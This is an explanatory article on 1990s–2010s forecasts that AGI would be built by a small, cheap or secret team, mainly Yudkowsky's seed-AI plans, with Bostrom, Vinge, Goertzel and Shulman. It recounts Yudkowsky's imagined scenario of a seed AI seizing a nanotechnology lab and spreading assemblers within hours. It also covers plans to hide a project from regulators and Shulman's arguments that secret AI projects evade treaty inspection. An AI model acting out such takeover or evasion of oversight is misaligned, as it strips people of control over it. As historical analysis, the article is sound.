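# Early forecasts that AGI would be built secretly by a small team

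## What did the early forecasts claim?

From the 1990s into the 2010s, many people who wrote about the risks of artificial intelligence expected the first human-level AI to come from a handful of programmers or one little-known laboratory. They expected the group to work on modest hardware and give the rest of the world little warning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, left the fullest record of this expectation, though others shared parts of it. The most capable AI systems have since come from large companies whose computing sites cost billions of dollars. The early writers made different claims, so how badly this counts against them varies.

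### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Yudkowsky proposed to reach it through a "seed AI", a term he said he had invented. As Yudkowsky (1999) explained in a mailing-list message, a seed AI understands its own source code and can rewrite it, including its architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, until it hits the limits of its hardware or becomes clever enough to produce nanotechnology. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. According to *Seed AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky founded, the program would probably begin with minimal intelligence and reach human level only after many rounds of rewriting. A small team looked sufficient largely because the programmers would only have to start the process.

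Some other terms describe AI as companies build it now. Compute is the amount of calculation a task takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. A training run is the one-off calculation that produces a model. Running the finished model to answer a question takes much less compute. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at its date. Its makers get much of its ability by buying compute for the training run, so the price of compute matters far more to them than to the makers of a seed AI, who hoped to get its ability from clever code.

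The idea of a machine that takes over its own improvement is older than any seed-AI project. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also thought it fairly probable that going from ordinary human ability to ultraintelligence would only double the cost. Yudkowsky kept the idea of an intelligence explosion but not Good's expectation that the first machine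 would be expensive. Good expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry and its price to be "exceedingly high". He estimated that simulating all the neurons of a human would take something like a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. He doubted that more than about 100 million pounds would be forthcoming, and suspected that even this would be hard to raise without building the machine first.

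### Three versions of the scenario

Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) summarizes the scenario that people used to discuss, in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or maybe months, through recursive self-improvement and with very little compute. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for the sudden rise. The summary is fair, but it combines stories that differ in who does the work.

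One scenario is a dedicated project, in which an organisation with a design, a staff and a budget sets out to build a seed AI and intends to be the one that succeeds. Yudkowsky's own institute fits this description, at least after he dropped the open-source effort of *The Plan to Singularity* in favour of a private research team.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the possibility of a lone programmer one short sentence in *Superintelligence* (2014): "A lone hacker scenario cannot be excluded either." The image of a basement comes from a phrase that Yudkowsky borrowed, "brain in a box in a basement". In the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, he describes a team in the basement, much like the AI programming teams of the day, that finds some deep new insights, combines them with other scientists' published work, and keeps working until it has an AI smart enough to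 reprogram itself. Byrnes uses the same phrase to illustrate very little compute, so it is unclear from the word "basement" alone whether a writer means one person, a few people or a small computer.

The scenario of a single private lab ahead of everyone else depends on the lab's lead, and the lab could have ten people or ten thousand. In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), the economist Robin Hanson described the claim he was arguing against as one AI team finding an architectural innovation powerful enough to take it from tiny to taking over the world within a few weeks. Bostrom thought that even if the rise took longer, the leading project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, his term for a lead large enough to let one project dominate the world.

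Bostrom was openly undecided about how large the team would be. He thought whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into software, would take many kinds of expertise and lots of equipment. A programmed AI might need a very large research programme, or a small group might manage it. He also described a mixture of the two, in which scientists around the world develop the insights and algorithms over many decades, and then an individual or small group adds the last idea and puts everything together. Yudkowsky's basement team similarly relies on published work. In both accounts, the team is small only if one excludes the many scientists whose results it used.

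### Small, cheap and secret

Whatever the scenario, the early forecasts tended to claim that the team would be small, the project cheap, and its existence unknown to outsiders. These are separate claims, and a project could fit any one of them without the others. If twelve researchers wrote the program on a billion dollars' worth of computers and published their progress every week, the team would be small, but the project would be neither cheap nor secret. If several thousand volunteers wrote the same program publicly in their spare time and ran it on a few ordinary machines, the project would be cheap, but neither small nor secret. A defence ministry could also develop it in secret with five thousand engineers and a dedicated power station, at enormous expense.

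People have reason to combine the three claims, since twelve people keep a secret better than five thousand, and a project that buys little hardware leaves little for outsiders to notice. But the links are loose, and a forecaster who makes all three claims is more likely to be wrong than one who makes only some of them. If each claim had an even chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be one in eight if they were independent and one in two if they were always true or false together. Since the claims support one another somewhat, a forecaster who gives each an even chance should put the chance of all three somewhere in between.

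A billion-dollar computing site is direct evidence against the claim that AGI would be cheap to build. It is also evidence against the claim of secrecy, to the extent that outsiders can see the site or trace the spending. It is only weak evidence about how many people had to understand the design.

A project can hide its existence or only its results. Yudkowsky told his audience in 2011 that the Singularity Institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped that everyone else would release theirs. The Institute's existence was public, since Yudkowsky had announced it as a public charity and invited donations by credit card in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. Bostrom expected governments to have strong security motives for nationalising any project that might produce superintelligence, and thought that sufficiently strong global institutions might place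 it under international control instead. Either step would require identifying the right project in time, which would be harder if the project concealed its existence.

### Plans, scenarios and forecasts

How much an author committed to also depends on the kind of statement they made. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) counts every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction and sorts these into four types, with some overlap. A timeline or outcome prediction states what will happen and often when, such as that an AI will pass the Turing test by 2000. A scenario is a conditional claim, such as that if someone makes an AI as able as a person, and it is easy to copy and inexpensive to run, mass unemployment will follow. A plan is a conditional claim that whoever carries it out will reach its goal. Issues and metastatements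 include claims about obstacles to AI or about the field as a whole, such as computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that AIs of most designs would develop certain dangerous drives.

The small-team forecast is that the first AGI will come from a small group with modest resources. It is an outcome prediction and does not need a date, which affects how it can be scored. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 predictions from 1950 to 2012 that did give a timeline and judged them little better than random guesses, with over a third placing AI 15 to 25 years ahead. A missed date is evidence against a timeline, but it does not settle who will build AGI or on what budget.

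Anyone who proposes to build AGI with ten people and a given sum of money must believe that such a team has at least a fair chance of success. The planner must therefore also believe, though the plan may never mention it, that the necessary computers will cost less than the budget and that the missing ideas are few enough for ten people to find. If the team means to be first, the planner must also believe that no richer rival will get there sooner.

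The 1955 proposal for a summer conference at Dartmouth College introduced the term "artificial intelligence". In it, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a two-month study by ten men. They thought a carefully selected group could make a significant advance in one summer on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. The team was small but not secret, and its organisers promised an advance rather than a finished mind. Armstrong and colleagues nonetheless judge the predictions very wrong, even though the organisers were as expert as anyone alive and had broken the problem down with care. They also point out that the plan depended on an unwritten assumption about computing power. The IBM 701, which Rochester had designed, had about nine kilobytes of memory (73,728 bits), so expecting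 AI on such machines meant assuming that most of the human brain's processing is unnecessary. In 1955 this assumption was neither obviously right nor obviously wrong.

A planner's commitment to a forecast is limited. The conditional goes untested if nobody carries out the plan, and the planner may consider it a long shot worth trying. Yudkowsky had written that he expected the entire seed AI project to cost less than a typical major corporation's Y2K work, the repair of software that would misread the year 2000. In a follow-up message, Yudkowsky (2000) decided that "expect" was probably too strong, replaced it with "currently visualize", and acknowledged that he could be badly wrong. This substantially weakened the claim as a forecast, but less so as a plan, because anyone who raises money and hires people based on a budget still needs it to be roughly right.

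Someone who warns that an event could happen commits to much less than someone who predicts that it will. Armstrong and colleagues split Omohundro's argument into a weak claim, that AIs could end up with the drives he described, and a strong claim, that they very likely would. They found the weak claim nearly certain and the strong one dependent on extra assumptions. Bostrom's sentence about the lone hacker is also a weak claim. It would still be true if a giant company built the first AGI, because he wrote only that he could not rule the hacker out. To refute him, a critic would have to show that no lone programmer could have done it, which is far harder than showing that none did. But the claim is less useful for being so weak, because "cannot be excluded" fits a probability of one in three as well as one in a million, and a government deciding whether to look for hackers would want to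 know which.

Authors also mix these types, sometimes within an hour. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky introduced the basement as a scenario, something "we tend to visualize". Forty minutes later he forecast that one project would cross the threshold of intelligence while humans were still doing all the other cognitive work on the planet. His remark about keeping insights private was a plan. Quoting only one of these remarks can make him look either more or less committed than he was.

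An author's later account of an old prediction is a poor guide to it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked AI research in a 1965 paper, later said he had never called its achievements impossible. Armstrong and colleagues give this statement no weight. In 1965 Dreyfus asked what researchers could do at the time towards building intelligent machines, and answered that they could do nothing directly.

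## What did the first plans for a seed AI say about staff, money and secrecy?

Yudkowsky at first expected the first AGI to come from a much larger effort than a small private team. In 1999 he hoped to borrow the world's spare computing power for a day, and in January 2000 he published a long plan that relied on volunteer programmers around the world and an entire new industry. He turned to a private team only after the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, for mostly theoretical reasons.

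### The October 1999 timeline

*The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999), a mailing-list post, gives its author's "hoped-for timeline" to the Singularity, meaning the creation of an intelligence smarter than any human. In the timeline, the Singularity Institute, which did not exist when he wrote, asks in July 2007 to use Planetary Computing Day, an imagined monthly holiday, held on the eighth, when computer owners everywhere donate spare processing time to a charity. The institute started the holiday and its sympathisers run it, so they grant the request for January 2008. The institute announces that it is testing an AI in a jargon-filled press release that avoids the word "Singularity". An imagined opposition group denounces the institute, but reporters have heard the argument for five years and mostly ignore it.

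On 8 January the seed AI starts running. At nine in the morning, US Eastern time, it gets past whatever had held it back and begins to rewrite itself completely. The only sign appears on a screen in one room at the institute. An hour later it takes over a small nanotechnology laboratory in the basement and makes an assembler, a microscopic machine that can build things molecule by molecule, including copies of itself. By eleven, assemblers are spreading through the atmosphere. The programs on the Internet have gone back to normal, so anyone watching at the US National Security Agency relaxes. The Singularity arrives everywhere at two in the afternoon.

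The project would use an enormous amount of hardware, but it would cost the institute little because other people would donate the computers. The institute, the test and the date would be public, and the staff would conceal only how much they expected from the test. Yudkowsky ended by writing that this was how "we ought to run things", which makes the timeline more a recommendation than a forecast, so the wrong date does not count for much against him. He already pictured the breakthrough happening in one room, but he did not yet think the people there could manage with only their own computers.

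### The Plan to Singularity

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky announced *The Plan to Singularity*, in which open-source AI development would set off the growth of an AI industry. Anyone may read and use the code of open-source software, and volunteers often write much of it. The operating system Linux was his main example.

Yudkowsky wrote in the Plan that he was describing how to change the future, not predicting it. His target was 2010, or preferably 2005, though he did not think this was the most likely date for success. He feared that someone would fight a war with nanotechnology that could kill everyone, and he guessed that there was until 2010 to build an AI first.

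He argued that the founders of AI research had planned small projects for very weak computers, and so had adopted mistaken theories of the mind on which a small project could succeed. In his view, a seed AI would need a tremendous amount of original code and design, and a team working alone would use up its resources on a few simple algorithms and the beginnings of its own tools. A true mind was "simply too complex to be developed by any one project" with realistic funding. This is close to the opposite of the small-team forecast, which he later adopted. A critic could therefore say that he, too, came to believe in a design because a few people could build it.

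His answer in 2000 was to divide the work as the builders of the World Wide Web had. A small group would write the core technology, as one had written the Web's protocols, and the rest of the world would supply the content. The core would consist of Flare, a new programming language, and Aicore, a general framework for AI programs. Other programmers would write modules for Aicore, each of which would let it reason about one subject, such as a company's cash flow or a program's source code.

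Yudkowsky expected businesses to use Aicore because it made software cheaper to write and debug, not for the sake of the Singularity. He put information technology at half of capital spending in the United States, so he thought even a tool with modest intelligence could attract a whole industry. Copies of the AI would share useful discoveries through a common pool, and later versions would learn to translate and optimise programs, eventually including their own code.

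Only then would the institute finish Elisson, the seed AI itself, building it from the best version of Aicore. Yudkowsky thought this stage might need a centralised effort, so even his most open plan could end with one project ahead of everyone else. But by then the project could draw on a large population of experienced AI programmers. Businesses would also have a reason to pay for the research, because they would profit immediately from the small improvements it produced.

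He considered a small private company but rejected it because he thought a venture capitalist would probably insist on keeping the architecture proprietary. The project would then have ten full-time developers instead of one full-time developer and a thousand volunteers, which he called "probably a net loss". He was also impatient with the idea that people should do great things on a tiny budget. He called the company that starts in a garage a romantic stereotype, and thought that anyone who built a mind and changed the course of an industry would probably not do it "on a shoestring".

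### What the money would buy

The Plan divides its budget into stages. Yudkowsky did not give them dates because he thought the institute would grow whenever a donor happened to appear.

| Funding | Staff and work | Premises and equipment |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 to $12,000 | A board of directors and charitable status, so that the institute could apply for grants | Perhaps a small website |
| About $100,000 to $1 million | At least two full-time developers, one on Flare and Yudkowsky on Aicore | Perhaps one shared workplace, not necessarily real offices |
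| About $10 million | Full-time development teams, professional writers, a paid promoter and a minimal start on Elisson | Central offices |
| About $100 million to $1 billion or more | Full research on Elisson, supporting work in cognitive science and large-scale publicity | Offices in Silicon Valley, a small nanotechnology laboratory and possibly a supercomputer |

He called the figures guesses, even in their order of magnitude, and asked readers who knew more about running charities to correct him. His one real comparison was with the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology charity that spent $404,000 in 1997 and listed 11 staff members in 1999.

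He wanted about $100,000 to begin work, with $300,000 available so that the project could survive for at least three years. He also outlined a version with no money, which would use at least three part-time volunteers he knew of, and expected it to be very slow. He warned that the Singularity was not likely to happen with only two full-time programmers, so his first serious budget was meant to produce early software and attract larger donations, not to fund the whole project.

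The highest level of funding was the only one at which he wrote that the institute should "definitely" reach the Singularity. Yet he also wrote that a staff of a couple of dozen, including publicists and a few researchers, could probably get there given unlimited time. This seems to conflict with his claim that a mind was too complex for any one project, unless the staff were to work alongside the volunteers and the new industry, as the rest of the Plan suggests. On that reading, the extra hundreds of millions would mainly buy speed, which he wanted because of the danger from nanotechnology. Even so, his schedule was tight. He did not expect Aicore to have a substantial number of users within four years, which left six years for everything else if the institute was to finish by 2010.

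### The final step and who would know about it

An earlier draft of the Plan had the seed AI running across the Internet, as in the October 1999 timeline. Yudkowsky switched to a supercomputer, mainly because he expected the public or governments to oppose the Internet version. A program spread over other people's computers would be a tempting target for regulation, and too many things could go wrong. The change was a large step towards the later picture of a single hidden machine, and he made it largely to avoid attention, not because he now thought a seed AI needed less computing power.

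He considered three possibilities for the moment when Elisson showed flashes of real creativity but ran up against the limits of the machines at hand:

- Adequate hardware is already in the institute's basement, and there is no problem.
- The institute can rent adequate hardware for a few days and "a couple of million bucks". It does so quietly and runs the latest version.
- Adequate hardware does not exist. The institute tries the best machine available, fails, continues its research and tries again when someone builds a significantly better supercomputer.

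He did not say which was most likely. In the middle case, the rental would have cost little compared with the whole programme, but more than the budget of the stage with two developers. An institute of that size would have needed a new donor before it could run the AI it had built. In the last case, the timing would depend on the computer industry, however good the institute's programmers were.

Yudkowsky expected the AI to pass quickly through roughly human ability. If it stopped there, the institute would reluctantly have to go public. Otherwise the AI would take over leading the project and use a laboratory in the basement to develop advanced nanotechnology. The laboratory would contain a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. Yudkowsky guessed that the work would take a couple of days, within a range of a couple of hours to a couple of weeks.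 He thought that keeping it secret for that long would be hard but possible. He said he was no expert in nanotechnology and could be "totally off base", so this part of the Plan is much weaker evidence of what he believed than the budget is.

Under the Plan, anyone would be able to read the code for years, but then a few people would run the decisive program without telling the world what they expected. Yudkowsky hoped that the companies renting out supercomputers would either believe in the Singularity or "turn a blind eye". He did not think a complete and enforceable ban on AI research was likely in the United States, but he wanted the project to be able to go underground if one came. It could move to Australia or, if necessary, China, keep copies of its materials in several countries, and let programmers submit encrypted code under concealed identities.

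The secrecy was meant to protect the project from opponents and had little to do with competitors. Yudkowsky did not worry that someone would use his published ideas to build a bad AI. He wrote that anyone bright enough to implement any part of Aicore without his help was bright enough to decide how to use it.

Even in this open plan, a few people would make the most important decisions. Yudkowsky wanted the engineers who best understood the seed AI to choose how to program its goals, rather than the institute's board, a government or a vote of the project's supporters. He dreaded a board of donors who had thought the Singularity sounded exciting but lost their nerve when the program was ready. Open source was part of his protection against this. The institute could not withhold the code, so the engineers could resign and take it with them if the board interfered. A closed project would need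 a different safeguard.

### The change after July 2000

Sometime between July 2000, when the Singularity Institute was founded, and April 2001, Yudkowsky added a note at the top of the Plan declaring much of it obsolete. He wrote that the AI industry might turn out to be unnecessary and that the institute did not currently plan to use open-source development. A private research team would design the seed AI in three stages, replacing the long sequence of versions of Flare and Aicore.

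He attributed the change largely to a better understanding of seed AI, which he had set out in the second version of a design document called *Coding a Transhuman AI*. He wrote that this understanding might make it possible to build a seed AI with fewer resources than he had thought, and that the old Plan would still be a valid fallback if the problem proved harder than expected.

This is thin support for such a large change. A few months earlier, Yudkowsky had thought that one private project with realistic funding could not do the work at all, and now a private team was his main plan. In lowering his estimate of the work, he was comparing an old theory of how to build a mind with a newer one, and the evidence for both was his own reasoning. He did not cite a working program that had been easier to write than he feared, or a team that had built part of a mind ahead of schedule. The original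 Plan had described the first version of Aicore as simply an idea, which would take at least a month of thought to turn into a design.

There is still a case for the revision. A good design can remove a lot of work, and the person who has spent longest on it is often the first to see where. Yudkowsky wrote only that the new approach "may" need fewer resources, and he kept the larger plan in reserve, which suggests he was not certain. He also lowered his hardware estimate in a message of January 2001.

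### Why the core work would be closed

A year after the institute's founding, a correspondent who signed as Reason asked why it had not set up a project on SourceForge, a website where programmers share open-source code. Reason suggested that ten or twenty people could work part-time under the institute's guidance. Yudkowsky replied on 12 July 2001 that he used to plan that way, but that reading the open-source advocate Eric S. Raymond had changed his mind. He now thought open source suited certain types of project, but not a generally intelligent AI.

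He gave three reasons. Volunteers work best on something people already understand, and he pointed out that Linux was not the first program of its kind. They are also hard to attract until there is a running program that does something interesting, and an AI might need a great deal of code before it did anything at all. Finally, open source works best when people in different places can write their parts with only rough coordination, but an AI would probably need "a very tightly knit team", especially at the beginning.

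Reason objected that a team could finish most of the high-level design first and then divide up the work. Yudkowsky replied the same day that a "living mind" would be a little more complicated than that. He said the institute could give a clearly defined part to a loosely associated programmer, perhaps a part-time volunteer, who would still be working on a closed-source project. The rest of the work would require continuous creativity and deep understanding from everyone on the team, and he expected the problem to grow as they tried to solve it.

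These are sensible points about managing software, and none of them concerns secrecy. Yudkowsky closed the project in 2001 because he thought strangers could not usefully contribute to it. By the 2011 debate he was talking about keeping the most important insights private. That policy has a different purpose, though the two would look much the same from outside.

Yudkowsky's reasons also don't establish the small-team forecast. They support the claim that a large, scattered group would do badly, but a small, close one might do badly too. Building a mind might take more work than any close-knit team can manage and also be impossible to split among volunteers, in which case neither of his plans would succeed. His remark that the problem would expand made this possibility harder to dismiss. To show that a small team was enough, and not just necessary, he still needed the claim that his new design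 had made the job much smaller.

Yudkowsky did allow for open-source tools, and said that the institute planned to release at least one. According to *Singularity Institute* (2011), a copy of an encyclopedia article about the organisation, the institute launched Flare as an open-source project eleven days later, on 23 July. It later let the project lapse and put more effort into Friendly AI, its name for the problem of building an AI that is reliably benevolent towards people. Flare had been the easiest and most conventional item in the original Plan, and Yudkowsky had recommended starting it early because the institute needed some successes. The lapse is weak evidence about how much the institute could build, since a change of priorities is not the same as a technical failure.

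### Whom the institute wanted to hire

In the original Plan, Yudkowsky did not count on finding more exceptionally talented people. He repeated a joke by John McCarthy, an organiser of the Dartmouth conference, that AI needed 1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects. He hoped to supply much of what was missing himself, and wrote that the principles he already had were enough for the Plan to proceed.

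By 2003 he was looking for much more in his colleagues. His page *So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer* divided the work into deep problems of AI and tasks that the institute could separate from them. Any decent "True Hacker", meaning a very able and devoted programmer, could do the separable tasks. Depending on how many of these there were, the institute might have a limited number of places for "nongeniuses", and he expected very tight competition for them. He was tempted to say that a doctorate in AI would be worse than useless, but he would not permanently disqualify anyone for having one. He explained that much of the page was there to scare people away.

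Jeff Kaufman, who quoted these passages in *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017), at first thought they were a parody of Yudkowsky. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of the Singularity Institute.) A machine-learning researcher he had spoken to thought a crank had written the page. Yudkowsky had also dropped Flare from the plan by then and expected the team to write its program in Java, an ordinary commercial language.

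The hiring standard gave the institute another reason to stay small. If hardly anyone is good enough to work on the central problem, a rich organisation cannot build a much larger team than a poor one. This helps explain how someone could expect a small charity to compete with companies that had thousands of engineers. But the argument depends on the problem needing rare insight. If ordinary good engineers can make progress by trying many things on expensive computers, the richer organisation can hire more of them and buy more machines.

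People close to the institute disagreed about how small the team should be. In September 2005, Justin Corwin replied to a message by Michael Wilson on SL4, a mailing list about the Singularity (Corwin 2005, *Fwd*). Wilson doubted that a large implementation team would add much. He had tried to design an AGI with other people and found it did not work for anything complicated, because the parts of the design depended too heavily on each other. He would not have been surprised if the first AGI was effectively the product of "one mad genius", perhaps with a team to follow instructions and build the supporting systems.

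Corwin thought this was a popular story with no evidence. He could not name anyone who had produced both the new theory and the complete final design of a complicated part of the modern world. His example was Google. Its founders, two graduate students, had not designed the computer clusters it ran on, the file system that held its data or the software that made its answers fast. Those systems determined much of what the company could do, even though Google looks like one simple idea. A lone designer would also get stuck, avoid the dull problems and repeat the same conceptual mistakes with nobody to notice.

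Wilson had direct experience of designing an AGI, but his collaboration showed only that one group had failed. Corwin's example was a finished system that worked, and it fits what later happened in AI much better. Still, their views were close by later standards. Corwin did not believe that AI needed a whole Microsoft business unit or a research centre like Xerox's PARC, and he left open whether a single company could contain the necessary culture.

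Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who wanted governments to regulate AI, predicted instead that wealthy organisations, not individuals, would operate the most powerful AIs. In *SIAI critique*, a response to the institute's guidelines for Friendly AI, he argued that governments would have to restrain these organisations much as they restrain companies that might sell dangerous cars or household chemicals. He added that people working towards the Singularity might resist regulation as interference with their research. Yudkowsky's preparations for moving a banned project overseas support that prediction, and Hibbard was also right that wealthy organisations would own the most powerful systems.

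### The institute's actual staff and money

The institute never assembled the team that Yudkowsky's revised plan called for during the 2000s. When the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) asked about its work and finances, the institute listed four full-time employees with salaries of about $50,000, $60,000, $80,000 and $36,000, the highest of which was Yudkowsky's. A programme for visiting fellows cost about $15,000 a month, presumably mostly for food and housing. The salaries and the programme together came to about $406,000 a year before other expenses, almost exactly what the Foresight Institute spent in 1997.

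The institute was thus well inside the original Plan's $100,000 to $1 million stage. Yudkowsky had expected to have at least two developers writing code by then, with himself on Aicore. In 2011 the institute instead told GiveWell that it was getting more people interested in its ideas and laying the groundwork to form a Friendly AI team at some point.

The institute had again changed its idea of the right recruit by the time of *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, a later planning post. It now wanted people especially skilled in mathematics, probably at the level of an International Mathematical Olympiad medalist, because they would have to create a lot of new mathematics. The post also proposed creating an endowment to pay core researchers and asking university departments and research institutes for advice on running such a team. The institute still wanted a small number of exceptional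 people, but they would have to solve theoretical problems before anyone could safely write the program.

Ten years after Yudkowsky decided that a private team would be enough, the institute had found the money for a small staff but was still preparing to recruit the exceptional programmers who were supposed to make a small staff sufficient. Since nobody hired that team and set it to work, this history is better evidence about the plan's practical side than about whether such a team could have built a seed AI.

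## Who else expected a small or hidden project?

Other writers mostly shared different parts of Yudkowsky's expectation. Some warned that the decisive step would come as a surprise, without saying who would take it. Others believed in a small, cheap team but wanted it to work in public, and some believed in a hidden project but assumed a government would run it. Bostrom considered most of these possibilities in 2014 and declined to choose between a lone programmer and a very large research programme.

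### Surprise and small groups in Vinge and Joy

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, told a NASA-sponsored symposium in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought the triggering event would probably be unexpected, "perhaps even to the researchers involved". He imagined them protesting that all their previous models had been catatonic and that they were only adjusting some parameters.

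Vinge forecast little warning but not secrecy, because the researchers in his scenario don't know that they have anything to hide. He did not say how many researchers there were or what their computers cost. He also expected signs beforehand, as machines took over increasingly high-level jobs and radical ideas became commonplace ever faster.

An AI project was only one of his four routes to superhuman intelligence. The others were large computer networks that "wake up" along with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the human mind. He thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely a much easier route than pure AI. He also wrote that progress with the Internet, as a tool combining people and machines, might bring the Singularity first, which would mean that millions of people had built it unintentionally.

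Vinge's remarks on prohibition come closest to the later worry about hidden projects. He thought every advance in automation brought such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it would merely ensure that someone else got there first. That someone could be a rival army or a foreign company as well as a small hidden team.

Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in the *Wired* magazine article *Why the future doesn't need us* that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would, for the first time, put whole new classes of accident and abuse within reach of individuals or small groups. Using these technologies would not require large facilities or rare raw materials. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of ..." Joy wrote. The Register (2000), a technology news site, reported that he therefore considered them more dangerous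 than the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction, and that he was particularly worried about robots escaping human control.

Joy's sentence is about using a technology, which can be much easier than inventing it. A large laboratory might need years to design a dangerous virus that a few people could then copy from the published recipe. Similarly, Joy could have been right about small groups even if a giant company built the first AGI, provided that others could then reproduce it cheaply. His warning is therefore weak support for the small-team forecast, although its proponents shared his view that knowledge mattered more than equipment.

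### Goertzel's team of 33

Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher, estimated how many people and how much money it would take to build AGI. He led OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, and had been refining the design behind it since about 1996. The magazine The New Atlantis (2009) reported that he had titled a 2006 talk "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" and said at the 2009 Singularity Summit that seven years were left. His ten-year forecast assumed that people really tried.

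Around 2010 Goertzel described the team he thought a serious attempt at AGI would need. He wanted about ten programmers to work on the AI itself, five on the infrastructure to run it efficiently across many machines, five on robots and five on a virtual world for the AI to inhabit. A system administrator, two testers, a project manager and someone to maintain the documentation brought the team to 30. Goertzel, his long-time collaborator Cassio Pennachin and a business manager brought the total to 33.

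He assumed each person would cost an average of $130,000 a year in an American city cheaper than Silicon Valley, for a total of about $4.3 million a year. He rounded this up to $5 million to cover a nice office and what he considered a powerful set of computers, which left about $700,000 a year for both. The project would cost $25 million over five years. He thought it might cost $35 million in Silicon Valley and as little as $10 million abroad.

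The $25 million was meant to fund an "AGI toddler", a system with roughly the abilities of a small child, which the team would then teach and study. Goertzel thought this might take three to eight years, and that getting from there to the level of a Nobel Prize-winning scientist might not take much longer. Like Yudkowsky's first budget, his therefore covered only part of the work of reaching AGI. He called it the minimum for reasonably fast progress and thought that far more money would probably speed things up.

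Goertzel had a plan for building AGI, and he expected the whole system to reach human level if its parts worked roughly as he thought they would. He admitted that several research problems, each about the size of a doctoral thesis, remained unsolved. His own experience gave reason for more doubt. From 1998 to 2001, his earlier company, Webmind, had a 45-person AGI research team, larger than the one he now wanted, which produced prototypes and lessons about what not to do. By his estimate, he and his colleagues had since implemented perhaps 40 per cent of the current design, largely choosing the parts that were useful for paid work. He warned that this would not give them 40 per cent of the full system's abilities, just as 40 per cent of a brain would not have 40 per cent of a brain's abilities.

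OpenCog's roadmap projected full human-level AGI for 2019 to 2021. Goertzel said that, as far as he could recall, he had always made such projections conditional on adequate funding. That condition makes them hard to refute, but it was a real one, because he had spoken to several people rich enough to fund the whole project and none had yet been confident enough in it to do so.

Goertzel expected AGI to come from a small, cheap project, but he wanted the work done openly. The code was open, and he and his co-authors had just finished a 900-page book explaining the design. Secrecy would have defeated his purpose, because he hoped for an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration impressive enough to make the world take AGI as seriously as the Soviet satellite had made it take space flight. He expected this to bring funding to his own project and to many others in parallel. When a reader asked whether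 bad people might use the published design first, he agreed that they could, but thought that people skilled in technology seldom wanted to cause mass destruction.

### Hiding from an arms inspector

The writers who took secrecy most seriously were often thinking about treaties. Carl Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) compared controlling AI with controlling nuclear weapons. Several authors had called for regulation to slow AI down and leave time to make it safe. Believers in the Singularity had replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such regulation, sometimes citing failed efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman set out to identify how the two cases differ.

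The difference that matters most for the small-team forecast is that AI research is harder to detect. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) explained in a later extended abstract that nuclear weapons require rare radioactive materials, large specialised equipment and other things that inspectors can easily identify, while AI research needs only skilled researchers and computing hardware. To verify an AI treaty, inspectors would have to monitor scientific staff and computers throughout every country that signed it. Detecting a violation late would also be of little use. Other countries can punish a state that breaks a nuclear agreement, but a state that had secretly set off an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to ignore them.

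Shulman and Armstrong thought such a project could be hidden, but they did not say it would be small. Their example was a state that launches an "AI Manhattan Project" to be the only one with advanced AI for a few months or years. A government could put thousands of people into such a project, and by their account it would still be hard to find, because its offices and computers would look like anyone else's. They argued that a treaty would be hard to verify if computers remained ordinary enough to escape notice, a condition that held well enough in 2011. As a remedy, they suggested that a country with a decisive lead could use early AI systems to enforce safety rules on everyone else.

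The economist James Miller argued that a secret AGI programme would be so easy to run that most countries might break a treaty against it, even though all would be better off if everyone complied. He extended the argument to companies, saying that each would take more risks as the number of developers grew, because it would assume that a competitor would take them anyway.

If a few people in an ordinary office could build AGI, review boards, treaties and research bans would mainly restrain those who were willing to register. Regulators would have to accept this or watch nearly everyone. Goertzel added that they would not know exactly what to look for, since nobody had clearly distinguished AGI from the specialised programs that businesses already used. He doubted that even an AGI Sputnik would give them enough warning, because human-level AGI might follow it before governments could negotiate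 a treaty.

Finding a secret AGI project might not have required watching everyone, because advanced research in most fields takes a lot of money, which investigators can often trace. How intrusive the surveillance would have to be therefore depended on how much AGI would cost to build, which none of these writers could establish.

### Bostrom on the size of the winning project

*Superintelligence* has the fullest discussion of the question, in a chapter on whether one project could get far enough ahead to dictate the future. Bostrom could not exclude a lone hacker, and he thought the size of the project would depend on the kind of AI. A system with many parts that people must tune to work together and then painstakingly fill with custom-made knowledge would probably take a larger project, he thought, while a small team or an individual might manage a simple system that depends only on getting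 a few basic principles right. He added that a small project was more likely to make the final breakthrough if earlier researchers had published most of their work or released it as open-source software.

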